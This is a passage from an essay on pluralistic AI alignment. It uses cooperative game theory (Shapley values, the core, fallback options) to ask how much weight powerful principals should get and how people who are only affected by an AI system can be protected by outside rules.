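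People who are not players do even worse. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes those who build, run, use or profit from an AI system from the larger group whom it affects. The two groups overlap, but someone who is only affected usually has no contribution to withdraw. Adding such people to the list of players doesn't help, because the Shapley value rewards only contributions and the core can also give them nothing. For example, if players 1 and 2 can produce 10 units with or without player 3, they can leave together and keep all 10, so no core outcome gives player 3 anything.

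Other methods avoid this by ignoring power. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aligns a model with opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, and limits how much a group can gain by manipulation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) has a language model simulate a negotiation among everyone involved, including those who are absent. These approaches are fairer to people without leverage, but they give a powerful principal no reason to stay.

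Critch makes the best case for taking outside power into account. If sharing a system isn't attractive enough, the parties will build separate ones, and then it no longer matters whose values the shared system would have served. If the parties are states, the result could be an arms race in which none of them spends enough time on safety. An agreement that gives a strong party less than it could get alone may therefore leave the weak party worse off too.

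This is a good argument for stability, but it doesn't justify giving anyone more for their outside power than stability requires. When player 2's fallback rises to 9, any efficient outcome that gives player 2 at least 9 is stable. Player 1 can then get up to √3 ≈ 1.73, with a weight of about 3.46, while Shapley's rule lowers that weight to 2. The principals could instead consider only the outcomes that no coalition would leave, with a small margin in case they have underestimated a fallback, and choose the fairest of these by some other standard. If nobody can realistically leave, as with the patients of a region's only hospital, the argument provides no reason to count outside power at all.

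Protecting people who aren't players requires rules from outside the game. Suppose a law makes every AI system, shared or separate, devote 2 of the 10 units to player 3. Players 1 and 2 then have 8 to divide whether they stay or leave, so they gain nothing by leaving. If the law covered only the shared system, they could get the full 10 by building their own.
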